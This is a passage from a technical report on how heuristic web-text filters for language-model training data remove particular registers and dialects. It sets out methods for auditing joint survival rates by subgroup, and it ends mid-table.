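In a control test, Zhang and colleagues ran 2,000 pages of technical documentation from seven open-source projects through their reproductions of FineWeb's and C4's pipelines. FineWeb's pipeline kept 0.3% of the pages, and C4's kept 55.3%. The letter rule caused the losses in FineWeb's pipeline, and C4 has no such rule. In the same study, FineWeb's pipeline kept 33% of English pages from the open web, and C4's kept 47%. Documentation was therefore about a hundredth as likely as an ordinary English page to pass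 FineWeb's pipeline, and slightly more likely to pass C4's.

The tokeniser probably explains most of this. Zhang and colleagues built their pipelines from DataTrove's filters. DataTrove leaves punctuation out when it checks a page's length, but its letter rule divides by all the tokens, including punctuation. If the letter rule left punctuation out of its total, the manual passage would score 98%. The team did not repeat the test with text split at white space, so the size of the tokeniser's effect is an inference from the code. It would be surprising if 99% of documentation pages failed when split at white space. A page of numeric tables might, but a page of instructions would fail only if more than a fifth of its space-separated strings had no letters.

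DeepMind's own corpus, which the original rules filtered, also provides some indirect evidence. Four of its six largest domains were academic or scientific, and GitHub and Stack Overflow together supplied 0.6% of its tokens. The survival rate is unknown because nobody reports how much text went into the filter, but a rule that removes nearly all technical writing would be unlikely to produce these figures.

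The 0.3% comes from seven projects, which may have only seven house styles however many pages each supplies. That makes it an unreliable estimate for all manuals. It also depends on whether the text came from finished web pages or from source files, which contain markup that readers never see. But even if the true rate were thirty times higher, FineWeb's pipeline would still remove more than nine in ten pages from manuals.

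C4's 55.3% looks much better than it is, because it counts a page as kept even when C4 deletes some of its lines. The manual passage has exactly five sentences on lines with an end mark, so C4 would keep it. But C4 would delete the first and fifth lines, the only two that show how to type the command.

OpenDCAI's documentation for its data-preparation toolkit, DataFlow, describes a version of the letter rule that counts only English letters and sets a minimum of 50%. A Chinese sentence scores zero. A mixed sentence in the documentation's examples scores 60%, which passes but would fall below Gopher's minimum. The Dolma and DataTrove code accepts letters from any script.

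NVIDIA's toolkit also has a rule, adapted from Gopher and intended only for English, that discards a page if more than 25% of its characters are neither letters nor digits. *FLUX* and *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* apply the same limit in addition to the letter rule. Punctuation makes up 9% of the characters in the manual passage, but if the program also counts spaces and line breaks, the figure is 26% and the passage fails. The creole passage would reach 23% by the same count, so the limit would leave little room for any English text.

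### Mean word length

Gopher's quality rules are meant to ensure that a document is what Penedo and colleagues call "actual natural language". Word length is a useful test because encoded data has very long strings without spaces, while a badly extracted page may have a space between every letter.

People who abbreviate heavily also write very short words. "u ok? im on my way so b rdy by 8 n txt me if u r l8" has 18 words and 34 characters excluding spaces, a mean of 1.9 characters per word. A single message would fail the length rule, but a long page of such messages would pass it and still fail the rule on mean word length.

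Spelling everything out barely helps, because friendly English full of pronouns and short verbs is close to the lower limit even when spelled correctly. "Are you OK? I'm on my way, so be ready by eight and text me if you are late." has a mean word length of 3.05 characters when split at white space. With a tokeniser that separates the punctuation and splits "I'm" in two, the mean falls to 2.75, below the limit.

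A page of shampoo ingredients is likely to fail the upper limit on mean word length. The ten words "water, sodium laureth sulfate, cocamidopropyl betaine, glycerin, phenoxyethanol, methylchloroisothiazolinone, methylisothiazolinone" average 12.2 characters, counting the commas. Languages that join words together run into the same limit, and *FineWeb2* gives German as an example.

Web addresses have an even stronger effect. A reading list with 40 words of five characters each and 20 addresses of 40 characters each has a mean string length of 1,000 divided by 60, or 16.7. At these lengths, a page fails once addresses make up more than one string in seven. RefinedWeb's pipeline deletes all addresses during text extraction, which brings the mean down to five. But the page then has only 40 words, so it fails the length rule instead.

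### Hashtags and trailing dots

The symbol rule allows one hash for every ten words. If a photographer writes 44 words about a sunrise and adds eight hashtags, the page has a ratio of 8/52, or 0.15, and the rule rejects it.

It also allows at most one ellipsis for every ten words, which is a problem for people who use dots instead of commas and full stops. "hope ur all well... we had a lovely day at the lake... kids are tired now..." has three ellipses in 16 words, a ratio of 0.19. A page written like this throughout will fail unless it averages at least ten words per ellipsis. If each thought has its own line, the page also fails the rule on lines that end with an ellipsis.

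Some of these rejections are intentional. *Scaling Language Models* lists social media posts among the text its quality filters are meant to remove, on the grounds that such posts can lack context, coherence or substance. If an auditor finds that the symbol rule removes social media text, the rule may be working as intended, even if the auditor disagrees with the aim.

The code can produce unintended results. Dolma's version counts the single ellipsis character but not three typed full stops, while DataTrove's counts both. Some word processors automatically replace three dots with the single character, so the same sentence can pass or fail in Dolma depending on the writer's software. Dolma also combines hashes and ellipses in one score by counting the words that contain either, while DataTrove tests each symbol separately. A 60-word post with four hashtags and four ellipsis characters, each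 attached to a different word, scores 0.13 in Dolma and fails. In DataTrove it scores about 0.07 on each test and passes. A heading marked with three hashes raises the score more in DataTrove, which counts three symbols, than in Dolma, which counts one word.

### Length

A 50-word minimum removes error messages, empty product pages and other scraps. It also removes haiku, dictionary entries, lost-dog notices and most captions. Lucy and colleagues found that 29% of pages from photography sites failed the length rule, compared with 13% from law sites.

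Whether a page passes often depends on how the website is designed. A forum that puts a whole thread on one page will usually pass, but if it gives each reply its own page, most of the replies will be too short. Two communities that write the same way can therefore have very different shares of their text kept because they use different forum software.

The upper limit of 100,000 words affects far fewer kinds of writing, mainly long novels, legal codes and manuals published on a single page. A book with a separate page for each chapter is not affected. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* reports that the upper limit removed 70.3 million documents and the lower limit 22.7 million, but its table may have these two rows swapped. 70.3 million documents of more than 100,000 words would contain over 7 trillion words, more than three times as many as the whole web portion of Dolma.

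### Repetition

*Scaling Language Models* gives two reasons for removing repetitive pages. The team had noticed that such pages were often uninformative, and training on them may encourage language models' tendency to repeat themselves. Penedo and colleagues add that crawling errors can duplicate text within a page.

Many texts that people recite or sing together are deliberately repetitive. All 26 verses of Psalm 136 end with the same words, "for his mercy endureth for ever" in the King James Bible. If a page puts the refrain on its own line, about half of its lines are duplicates, which exceeds the 30% limit. If each verse is on one line, the page passes that test because no two lines are the same. But the refrain still makes up more than a third of the text, which exceeds the 15% limit for repeated five-word runs. A call-and-response song has the same structure if the leader sings a new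 line each time and the group repeats the same answer.

Ordinary songs can fail too. Suppose a song has three eight-line verses, each followed by the same four-line chorus. Duplicate lines make up 33% of the song by Dolma's count and 22% by DataTrove's, so it passes the line test only in DataTrove. DataTrove still rejects it, because the second and third choruses make up about a fifth of the text and exceed the limit on repeated five-word runs.

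A page can fail the repetition rules even when nothing in it repeats. Dolma and DataTrove both apply their limit on the most frequent four-word run even when that run occurs only once. In a ten-word caption, any four-word run fills roughly 40% of the text, far above the limit of 16%. This is one reason the length and repetition rules so often remove the same pages. An auditor therefore can't take a high failure rate on the repetition rules as evidence that a group's writing is repetitive.

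### Signs of a wrong rejection

A few quick checks can help a reader decide which rejected pages to examine more closely. None is conclusive, and several are easy to automate.

| Rule | The rejection is probably right if | The page deserves a closer look if |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words | The page is a string of keywords in no particular order | Short words that aren't on the list recur throughout, like "di", which appears five times in the creole passage |
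| Words with a letter | Most of the strings between spaces are numbers or symbols | The share rises above 80% when the program ignores punctuation |
| Mean word length | Words are run together, or have spaces between their letters | The mean returns to the normal range without the web addresses, or the short words are familiar abbreviations |
| Symbols | Little remains without the hashtags, or each ellipsis cuts off a teaser for another page | The rest of the text forms sentences, or the dots fall where a speaker would pause |
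| Length | The text breaks off, or consists only of the site's header | The piece is complete, and other pages on the site are just as short |
| Repetition | Identical lines follow one another, or sit together at the top or bottom of the page | A line returns at regular intervals with new lines in between |

### Small totals and small groups

These checks are useful even for a rule that removes few pages, because those pages could include most of the text of a particular kind. The symbol rule failed only 0.135% of pages in the test by Lucy and colleagues. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* reports that its version removed 0.02% of about 3.6 billion documents, or 734,300 documents. If the pool contained a million pages of captions with hashtags, the rule could have removed 73% of them without changing that total.

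The most that a rule can remove from a group is its removal rate for the whole pool divided by the group's share of the pool. For a rule that removes 0.1% of all pages, the limits are:

| Group's share of the pool | Largest possible loss for the group |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1% |
| 1% | 10% |
| 0.2% | 50% |
| 0.1% or less | 100% |

A low overall removal rate therefore means that a rule does little harm to a large group, such as news or business pages. It puts almost no limit on the harm to a group smaller than the rate itself, and pages in an English-based creole are likely to be such a group. The limit for large groups holds only for a marginal removal rate, not for the first-failure counts from a pipeline like *FLUX*, which stops testing a document at its first failure.

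## Measuring joint survival for a subgroup

An auditor can't work out a group's joint survival from the rules' separate removal rates, so the auditor has to run the rules on a sample of documents. The work has six steps:

1. Draw a random sample from the pool before any filter has run.
2. Label each document with its group.
3. Run every rule on every document, including documents that have already failed one.
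4. Save the results as a pass record, with a row for each document and a column for each rule.
5. Calculate each group's survival figures from the pass record.
6. Run the real cascade, with all its edits, on the same documents and compare the survivors.

### Sampling and labelling

A sample taken after the first few filters leaves out whatever those filters removed. Lucy and colleagues started from pages that a language classifier had scored above 0.5 for English, and they acknowledge that this probably excluded some English pages. Their survival rates therefore apply only to pages that passed that test. Text extraction has to come before the sample because the rules operate on text. An auditor who also saves the raw pages can later test a different extractor.

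Deduplication can lower the document survival rate without losing any writing. If a crawl holds five copies of a page and deduplication keeps one, the rate is 20%, although the text survives. Soldaini and colleagues report that in Dolma, removing repeated web addresses alone discarded 53.2% of documents. It is therefore better to sample distinct texts and count a text as surviving if any copy does.

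The group labels should come from something the rules don't measure. A program that recognises forum threads by their short lines will mostly find threads that fail a short-line rule, so the audit will exaggerate the rule's effect on forums. Lucy and colleagues avoided this problem by taking their labels from each website's "about" page and testing the filters on a different, random page from the same site. Their country labels were right for an estimated 91% of the websites that had one. However, such a label describes the site's owner, while the tested page could be a delivery policy that anyone might have written.

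### Running every rule on every document

To save computing time, production code usually stops testing a document once it fails one filter. The audit has to run every filter on every document, which costs little on a sample. *Olmo 3* lists each step's share of the processing time for its 252.6 billion documents. If every step had also processed the documents that earlier steps removed, at the same price per document, the total cost would have risen from $11,300 to roughly $46,000, or less than two dollars per ten million documents.

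The pass record should include the measured values as well as the pass-or-fail results. If it shows that a page's mean word length is 2.9, the auditor can try a limit of 2.8 without rerunning the filters. Each row should also include the page's address, group and length in tokens, and the record as a whole should include the version of the filter code.

For steps that depend on the rest of the pool, such as deduplication, the auditor has to look up the sampled documents in the output of a full production run.

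RedPajama-v2, a web corpus that the company Together released in 2023, can save much of this work. It includes more than 40 precomputed signals for each document, such as word count, mean word length, repetition measures and the share of lines that end in punctuation. An auditor can apply C4's or Gopher's thresholds to many of these signals directly. Deas and colleagues note that the corpus is meant for experiments with filtering, not for training as it stands.

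But RedPajama-v2 was already filtered. The CCNet tool had sorted its pages by language and deleted common paragraphs. The signals also cover only the pages that CCNet placed in the top two of three bands for similarity to Wikipedia. Informal writing is probably over-represented in the bottom band, which has no signals, so a dialect audit that uses this corpus could miss the pages most at risk of exclusion.

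### A worked example with 1,000 documents per group

In an invented example, an auditor samples 1,000 forum threads and 1,000 news articles and runs three filter rules on every document. Each document then has one of eight possible combinations of passes and failures.

| Rules failed | Forum threads | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 550 | 780 |
| Length only | 90 | 80 |
| Symbols only | 70 | 30 |
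| Stop words only | 60 | 30 |
| Length and symbols | 40 | 10 |
| Length and stop words | 80 | 30 |
| Symbols and stop words | 20 | 10 |
| All three | 90 | 30 |

The remaining figures follow from these counts. In total, 90 + 40 + 80 + 90 = 300 threads fail the length rule, so its marginal removal rate for threads is 30%.

| | Forum threads | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Fail length | 30% | 15% |
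| Fail symbols | 22% | 8% |
| Fail stop words | 25% | 10% |
| Product of marginals | 41.0% | 70.4% |
| Joint survival | 55% | 78% |
| Dependence ratio | 1.34 | 1.11 |

The survival ratio is 0.55/0.78, or 0.71. Multiplying the separate pass rates would have given 0.58, which is too low because the threads' failures overlap more than the articles' do.

Three further figures for each rule help to show which one causes the loss. The table gives them for the threads.

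| Rule | Threads that fail it | Threads that fail only this rule | Removals credited to it, averaged over all orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 300 | 90 | 180 |
| Symbols | 220 | 70 | 130 |
| Stop words | 250 | 60 | 140 |
| Total | 770 | 220 | 450 |

Dropping one rule recovers only the threads that fail that rule alone, which are counted in the third column. Dropping the length rule recovers 90 threads and dropping the stop-word rule recovers 60, but dropping both recovers 230, because another 80 threads fail both of these rules but pass the third. More than half of the 450 lost threads fail at least two rules, so changing a single rule can't recover them.

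### Order and blame

The last column of that table removes the effect of filter order on first-failure counts by averaging over the six possible orders. The length rule's count would be 300 threads if it ran first and 90 if it ran last, and its average is 180.

The average can be calculated without running the rules six times, because in a random order each of the rules that a document fails is equally likely to come first. The average therefore splits the document equally among those rules. The length rule gets all of the 90 threads that fail only that rule, half of the 120 that fail it and one other, and a third of the 90 that fail all three, for a total of 90 + 60 + 30 = 180. Economists call this average the Shapley value and use it to divide a joint cost among the people who caused it.

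These averages always add up to the total removed, so they can also show how much each rule contributes to the gap between two groups. For news articles, the same calculation attributes 110 removals to length, 50 to symbols and 60 to stop words. The forum threads' survival rate is 23 percentage points lower, of which the length rule accounts for 7 points and the other two for 8 each. Fewer threads fail the symbol rule than either of the others, yet it contributes more to the gap than the length rule does.

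The averages don't predict how many documents changing a rule would recover. The length rule has an average of 180, but dropping it recovers half that number. An auditor should report the average to describe who loses text to which rule, and the number of documents that fail only a given rule to describe what changing that rule would recover.

*Olmo 3* calls its heuristic filters "commutative" and uses this to justify putting the slow English filter near the end. If no step edits the text, the order of the filters doesn't affect which documents survive, but it can change the share of removals attributed to each rule.

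Two of that pipeline's own steps show the effect of editing. One deletes lines that contain boilerplate phrases such as "read more...". Another discards a page that has fewer than five sentences, or in which at least 20% of the sentences are questionable, for example because they contain many capitalised words. Consider two short pages:

| Page | Line deletion first | Sentence rule first |
|---|---|---|
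| Five sentences, one of them boilerplate | Four sentences remain, so the page goes | The page passes, then loses one line |
| Ten sentences, two questionable, one of which is also boilerplate | One of nine sentences is questionable (11%), so the page stays | Two of ten are questionable (20%), so the page goes |

Swapping the steps reverses the outcome for both pages. The number of surviving pages stays the same, so an auditor who compared only totals would conclude that order made no difference.

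### Comparing the pass record with the real cascade

The pass record is based on the original text, but when a cascade deletes lines, later rules test a shorter version. The auditor therefore runs the real cascade on the same sample and matches its results with the pass record document by document.

Suppose the cascade in the forum example also deletes lines before applying its three rules, and 470 threads survive instead of 550.

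| | Survive the real cascade | Removed by the real cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Pass every rule on the original text | 455 | 95 |
| Fail at least one rule on the original text | 15 | 435 |

The net loss of 80 threads combines two opposite effects. The 95 threads in the upper right are induced failures, while the 15 in the lower left pass only because of the editing, perhaps because the deleted lines were full of symbols. If 765 news articles survive the real cascade, the survival ratio is 0.47/0.765, or 0.61, compared with 0.71 from the pass record. In this example, the line filter increases the threads' disadvantage even though it rejects no documents itself.

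To identify the rule behind each induced failure, the auditor can save the text after each edit and run all the rules again on each saved version. This matters most for a pipeline that relies on line deletion, such as *FLUX*. Comparing the survivors with the pass record is useful even for a cascade that makes no edits. The two should match exactly, and any difference points to an error in the code or a mismatched version.

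If a cascade edits text, the set of rules a document fails depends on the order of the steps. Dividing each removal among the rules the document fails then no longer gives each rule's true average share over all orders. Testing every order soon becomes impractical, since ten steps can be arranged in 3.6 million ways. A simpler measure is to run the cascade in its actual order, leaving out one step at a time, and count how many more documents are kept each time.

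### How many documents to sample

For a survival rate near 50%, a sample of 2,400 documents gives a 95% margin of error of two percentage points either way:

n = 0.25 × (1.96 / 0.02)² ≈ 2,400

This number applies to each group, not to the whole sample. A survival ratio has more uncertainty than either of the rates it compares. With 1,000 documents in each group, the ratio of 0.71 in the example has a 95% interval of about 0.66 to 0.75. Low survival rates also require larger samples. If a cascade keeps 1% of a group, 2,400 documents yield about 24 survivors, and the true rate could plausibly be 40% higher or lower than the measured one.

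The formula assumes that the documents are independent, but pages from one website share a template and often a style, so they tend to pass or fail together. The usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of pages per site and ρ is the correlation between pages on the same site. If 2,400 threads come from 24 forums with 100 threads each and ρ is 0.1, they carry as much information as about 220 independent threads, and the margin grows from 2 points to 6.6. Lucy and colleagues took one page per website, which avoids the problem. An auditor who needs several pages per site can estimate the margins by repeatedly drawing whole sites at random, with replacement, and recalculating every figure.

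Measuring a small group requires a very large initial sample. In RedPajama-v2, the least filtered of the corpora that Deas and colleagues examined, a classifier labelled 0.18% of documents as African American Language (AAL). At that rate, an auditor has to search about 1.3 million documents to find 2,400 with the label. In the first RedPajama corpus, where the share was 0.007%, the auditor would have to search about 34 million. After labelling a large random sample, the auditor can run the rules on just the small group's documents and a few thousand of the others. The survival rates within each group stay valid, but any figure for the whole pool must weight each group by its share of the original sample.

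### Correcting for wrong labels

Automatic labels for a dialect can be wrong more often than they are right, so the survival rate of a labelled group may mostly describe other writing. If the auditor knows how many labels are correct, a simple correction is possible. Let q be the share of the labelled documents that truly belong to the group, o the observed survival rate of all the labelled documents, and m the survival rate of the mislabelled ones. The true group's survival rate is then

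s = (o − (1 − q) × m) / q

Suppose that 100 documents are labelled as belonging to a subgroup, but only 40 truly belong. If 50 of the 100 survive filtering, and the 60 mislabelled documents survive at a rate of 60%, then 36 of the survivors are mislabelled. The other 14 are true members, so the subgroup's true survival rate is 14/40, or 35%. This is 25 points below the rate for the mislabelled documents, whereas the uncorrected rate of 50% is only 10 points below it.

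This calculation assumes that the auditor knows how often the mislabelled documents survive. It is tempting to use the survival rate of ordinary pages, but mislabelled pages are not ordinary, because something in them led the classifier to choose the wrong label. Deas and colleagues found that many of the texts mislabelled as AAL were lists of search terms and artists' names, which filters may well remove more often than ordinary prose. The result is very sensitive to this rate:

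| Survival of mislabelled documents | True group's survival |
|---|---|
| 40% | 65% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 35% |
| 70% | 20% |

The value of q must also come from the unfiltered sample. In the example, true members make up 40% of the labelled documents before filtering but only 28% of the survivors (14 of 50). An auditor who checked labels in the finished corpus and used 28% as q would get a survival rate of 24% instead of 35%. The label checks by Deas and colleagues have this limitation, since their annotators read texts from two versions of C4 that had already been through most or all of its filtering rules.

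Dividing by q also magnifies random error. When q is 40%, a margin of error of 2 percentage points on the observed rate becomes 5 points on the corrected rate, before allowing for uncertainty in q and m.

The most direct solution is to have people check a random part of the labelled sample and calculate survival only for the documents they confirm. If they check 600 documents and confirm 240, a survival rate of 35% has a margin of about 6 points, and the estimate needs no assumption about the mislabelled documents. The checkers should not see which documents passed the filters. Neither method accounts for members of the group that the classifier missed, whose writing may be closer to the mainstream and may survive more often.

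### Overlap in published measurements

The overlap analysis for Dolma is one of the largest published. It covered five filters (the Gopher rules, deduplication, personal information, toxicity, and the removal of text that also appears in test sets) in three bands of 24 million, 20 million and 43 million documents. Correlations were generally low, and Soldaini and colleagues had not expected their quality, content and deduplication filters to "overlap very little" in what they remove. The Gopher rules correlated negatively with deduplication, and the personal information filter correlated positively with the toxicity filter, probably because hate speech is often directed at particular people.

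These correlations can't replace a pass record. Soldaini and colleagues treated two filters as agreeing on a document if both had tagged any span of it, but tagged documents aren't always removed. In most documents with personal information, the pipeline replaces the email address or phone number and keeps the rest. Also, because only about 0.02% of documents contain personal information, the correlation between that filter and one that flags 15% of documents couldn't exceed 0.034, even if the second filter flagged every document the first did.

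More recently, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) found much greater overlap. For *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, they ran three filters separately on a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, and also ran a reproduction of RefinedWeb's rules that includes all three.

| Filter | Tokens kept |
|---|---|
| English only | 28.2% |
| Repetition rules | 45.3% |
| Stop-word rule | 50.4% |
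| Product of the three | 6.4% |
| All of RefinedWeb's rules | 13% |

If the three filters were independent, they would keep 6.4% of the tokens. The full set of filters keeps twice as much, even though its other rules can only remove more tokens. The dependence ratio for the three filters is therefore at least 2.

The two results are compatible because the filters ran on different pools of text. Dolma's filters ran on text that CCNet had already restricted to English, while Mohri and colleagues started with every language in the crawl. A page in Japanese fails the English filter and will usually fail the English stop-word rule too. So some of the overlap probably reflects the mix of languages and may disappear when the auditor looks only at English pages. Dolma's analysis also compared filters with very different purposes, such as finding copies and finding insults, which are less likely to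 remove the same pages.

Neither measurement is broken down by register or dialect. Lucy and colleagues measured the Gopher rules jointly for different groups of websites but didn't combine them with the nine other filters in their study. They encourage research on layered filters. In the closest later work, the documentation test, Zhang and colleagues ran complete pipelines but covered only one register. No published study appears to report both separate and joint removal rates by register or dialect for a full cascade, although the data and tools for such a study have been available for years.

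### Choosing an acceptance threshold

Interpreting a survival ratio requires a threshold for what counts as too low. The best-known one comes from United States employment law. Under guidelines that four federal agencies adopted in 1978, a selection rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate is generally evidence of adverse impact. A ratio above four-fifths can still count as adverse impact, and a lower one may not, for example when the numbers are very small.

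The forum example shows why it matters whether the auditor applies such a threshold to each rule or to joint survival. Taken separately, the three rules pass the threads at 0.82, 0.85 and 0.83 times the rate of the news articles, so each rule satisfies the four-fifths convention, but the joint survival ratio is 0.71, which falls below it. The problem gets worse with more rules. If each of ten successive rules passes the remaining pages of one group at 0.8 times the rate of the other, the final ratio is 0.11. To keep the final ratio at 0.8, the ten ratios would have to average about 0.98.

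In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the US Supreme Court considered the opposite situation, in which one stage failed the test but the whole process passed. Connecticut required candidates for promotion to pass a written exam, and 54% of Black candidates passed compared with 80% of white candidates, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 13.5% of the white ones, and argued that this result answered the complaint about the exam. The Court disagreed by five votes to four, holding that the law protects each individual's opportunity to compete, so a good overall result for a group doesn't excuse a discriminatory barrier that kept some of its members out.

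An auditor can borrow the practice of checking each stage as well as the final result, but neither the convention nor the ruling is a standard for training data. Both concern people who applied for a job, whereas most people who write web pages never asked to be in a training set. Employers can also defend a test by showing that it measures something the job requires, and there is no agreed equivalent for a web page.

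The Court's reasoning about individuals also applies poorly to training data. A rejected candidate gains nothing when the employer promotes someone else from the same group, but a model can learn a register from other pages. Adding a second source of forum text can therefore be a reasonable remedy for a filter that removes threads. Repeating the surviving threads is a weaker remedy because it can't restore the kinds of thread that the filter removed.

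No experiment has shown that a model's ability to handle a group's writing drops sharply below a survival ratio of 0.8. With law as the comparison, the 0.8 convention would flag five of the fifty topics in Lucy and colleagues' test of the Gopher rules: fashion; furniture and jewellery; online stores; products; and a cluster defined by fragments of web addresses. Art and photography, at about 0.80, would narrowly pass.

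A threshold is more useful as a signal to read the removed documents than as a pass mark. The auditor should choose the threshold and the comparison group before seeing any results, and should account for the margin of error. With 50 groups, the one with the highest survival rate may rank first partly by chance, so a large, ordinary group makes a more stable comparison. A builder may also want a minimum number of tokens for each group, because a ratio of 1 is little help to a group that had almost no text in the pool before filtering.

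## Comparing survival across registers and genres

To compare how well forum threads and news articles survive a cascade, an auditor needs a register label for every page in the sample. Researchers have trained classifiers to assign these labels, and several large corpora now include them. An auditor who knows a register's share of a corpus before and after filtering can calculate its survival rate. But for the C4, Gopher and RefinedWeb rules, the published shares cover only text that passed the rules.

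### Labelling registers automatically

Many automatic labels follow the scheme of CORE, a collection of nearly 50,000 English web texts that people sorted by register. The scheme has eight main classes, listed in *Explaining Classes through Word Attribution* (2021), and a ninth, for machine-translated text, came later. Henriksson, Myntti and colleagues built a larger collection of 72,504 documents in 16 languages and trained a classifier for 25 registers (*Automatic register identification for the open web using multilingual deep learning*, 2024). Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues used the classifier to label HPLT v2, a web collection that covers 193 languages (*An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)*, 2025). The table gives their results for English.

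| Main class | Typical pages | Share of English pages |
|---|---|---|
| Informational Description | Wikis, information sites | 27.1% |
| Narrative | News, blogs | 18.1% |
| Informational Persuasion | Advertisements, commercial sites | 10.8% |
| Interactive Discussion | Forums | 6.5% |
| Opinion | Reviews, opinion blogs, sermons | 5.4% |
| Machine Translation | Any machine-translated page | 3.3% |
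| How-to-Instructions | Recipes, instructions | 1.8% |
| Lyrical | Song lyrics, poems | 0.5% |
| Spoken | Interviews, speeches | 0.2% |
| More than one main class | | 23.6% |
| No class | | 2.5% |

The classifier's mean F1 score, which penalises both wrong and missing labels, was 77% in the five languages used to train it and 66% in eleven others. This score pools all classes, so it mostly reflects the common ones. Rare classes are much more vulnerable to errors. Mislabelling 0.4% of Informational Description pages as Spoken, for example, would make about half of all Spoken labels wrong.

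The classifier scores each class separately, and a page gets every label that scores above a threshold, here 0.4. A recipe that opens with a story may therefore count as both Narrative and How-to-Instructions. *Beyond the English Web* (2021) calls such pages hybrids. In HPLT v2's English text, they outnumber every class except Informational Description. An auditor can treat hybrids as a separate group or count each one in all of its classes, but has to use the same method and threshold before and after filtering.

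### Register and topic

A page about knee injuries could be a news report, a clinic's advertisement or a forum thread, and a rule on line endings would treat the three very differently. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) labelled pages by both topic and format, with 24 categories for each. A format is close to a register, although some formats, such as "Product Page" and "User Review", are narrower. They merged comment sections with discussion forums because language models could not reliably tell the two apart.

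Topics and formats were almost unrelated. Their normalised mutual information was 0.10, on a scale from 0 for independent labels to 1 for labels that determine each other. When Wettig and colleagues used software to sort pages into 24 clusters of similar content, the clusters matched the topics (0.46) much better than the formats (0.13). An auditor who relies on automatic clusters could therefore miss a large difference between registers.

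The format labels came from a small classifier trained to imitate a large language model, Llama 3.1 405B. On the 79% of pages where the large model was confident, the classifier agreed with it 91.8% of the time overall and 80.5% of the time for the format with the lowest agreement. Agreement on the remaining pages is probably lower.

### Calculating survival from shares

A register's survival rate is

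register survival = overall survival × (share after filtering / share before filtering)

Suppose a pool contains 10,000 pages, including 1,000 forum threads, and a cascade keeps 2,500 pages, including 400 threads. The threads' share rises from 10% to 16%, and their survival rate is 25% × 16/10 = 40%. The cascade removes 60% of the threads and about 77% of the other pages. Someone who saw only the shares might conclude that the filters had added forum text.

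The ratio of two registers' survival rates can be calculated without the overall rate, which cancels out. In this example, threads survive at (16/10) / (84/90) = 1.71 times the rate of other pages. The overall rate can still be used to check the shares. If a cascade keeps a quarter of a pool, no register's share can grow more than fourfold, so a larger increase would mean that the two sets of shares are not comparable.

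Both shares must use the labels of the original pages. If an auditor reruns the classifier after a line filter has deleted most of a thread's replies, the remaining text may get a different label, and the formula would count the thread as lost.

The shares and the overall rate must also use the same unit, either documents or tokens. In *FLUX*'s counts for one 2025 crawl, Gopher's minimum-length rule accounts for 71% of the documents that the quality rules removed but only 8% of the tokens, because the pages it removed averaged 52 tokens. The letter rule accounts for 19% of the documents and 39% of the tokens, and the pages it removed averaged about 950 tokens.

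### Format survival under quality classifiers

Wettig and colleagues give the format shares of a corpus before and after two quality classifiers each selected about 30 billion of its 200 billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu scores a page's educational value. DCLM-fasttext scores its resemblance to a reference set that consists mostly of conversations with GPT-4. Overall survival was 15% in both cases, and applying the formula gives these rates:

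| Format | Share before | Survival, FineWeb-Edu | Survival, DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Article | 3.6% | 63% | 29% |
| Academic Writing | 2.7% | 54% | 27% |
| Tutorial | 3.6% | 28% | 21% |
| News Article | 9.0% | 11% | 7% |
| Personal Blog | 22.9% | 11% | 17% |
| Creative Writing | 1.9% | 10% | 43% |
| Audio Transcript | 2.5% | 10% | 31% |
| Comment Section | 8.3% | 8% | 22% |
| Product Page | 11.5% | 5% | 4% |
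| User Review | 1.9% | 2% | 10% |

DCLM-fasttext raised the share of comment sections from 8.3% to 12.4% even though it discarded 78% of their tokens. The table is also evidence that quality classifiers do not always favour formal prose. DCLM-fasttext kept comment sections at more than three times the rate of news articles, whereas FineWeb-Edu kept them at a lower rate.

These rates don't measure the effect of heuristic rules, because the published shares begin with the 200 billion tokens that remained of 1.64 trillion after RefinedWeb's rules and deduplication. Comment sections would have survived those steps at about twice the average rate if they made up 4% of the English text beforehand, but at about half the average rate if they made up 17%.

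### Register shares in the HPLT collections

HPLT v2 may offer the easiest way to measure register survival under rule-based filtering. Its builders released the text with register labels, both before cleaning (21 terabytes) and after (15 terabytes). The cleaning removes whole documents and doesn't edit the text, so the labels remain valid. An auditor could count each register in both versions and apply the formula. Nobody appears to have published the register shares for the two versions side by side.

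The cleaning removes documents of fewer than 500 characters, documents that average fewer than five words per segment, pages on a list of adult sites, and documents with a low score from a tool that combines several heuristic tests. The washing machine thread has 323 characters, so it would fail the length rule. If a segment is a line, the thread would narrowly pass the five-word limit, with an average of 5.4 words per line.

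The cleaned version also leaves out pages that robots.txt files had closed to the crawlers. An auditor would need to exclude these pages from the earlier version to avoid counting the site owners' choices as an effect of the cleaning rules. Some discussion is missing from both versions because Burchell and colleagues set their text extractor to drop comments and tables, so the cleaning rules may never have tested the comments on a blog post.

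Comparing one release with the next is a poor substitute. In *HPLT 3.0*, Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) report that news and sales descriptions are the most common narrower classes in the new release, whereas blogs and encyclopedia articles were in HPLT v2. They think the likely cause is deduplication across all crawls instead of within each crawl. But they also added new crawls and retrained the register classifier, and either could change the shares.

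Labels for filtered text are now plentiful. In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) released more than three billion annotations of existing corpora, including each document's content type. Labelling a sample of unfiltered text would take much less compute. Their largest model labels a million documents in about 10 hours on one H100 processor, so 100,000 pages would take about an hour. Idahl and colleagues tested the labels only against those of another language model, so people would still need to check some of the labels by hand.

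### What each register contributes to training

Myntti and colleagues studied how useful each register is for training, not how much of it survives filtering. They used the English part of HPLT v2 before cleaning, and removed only documents of up to 200 characters and a few extremely long ones. They trained separate models on each of the nine main classes, on each of two narrower classes (News and Description), and on hybrids of How-to-Instructions and Informational Description. For comparison, they trained a model on a random sample of the whole collection and another on FineWeb.

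Each model had 1.71 billion parameters and trained on about 100 billion tokens. Three of the sets had fewer tokens than that, so their models trained on the same text more than once, about 1.4 times for the hybrids, three times for Spoken and five times for Lyrical. The table gives average accuracy on nine multiple-choice benchmarks, where guessing would score roughly 31%.

| Training text | Average accuracy |
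|---|---|
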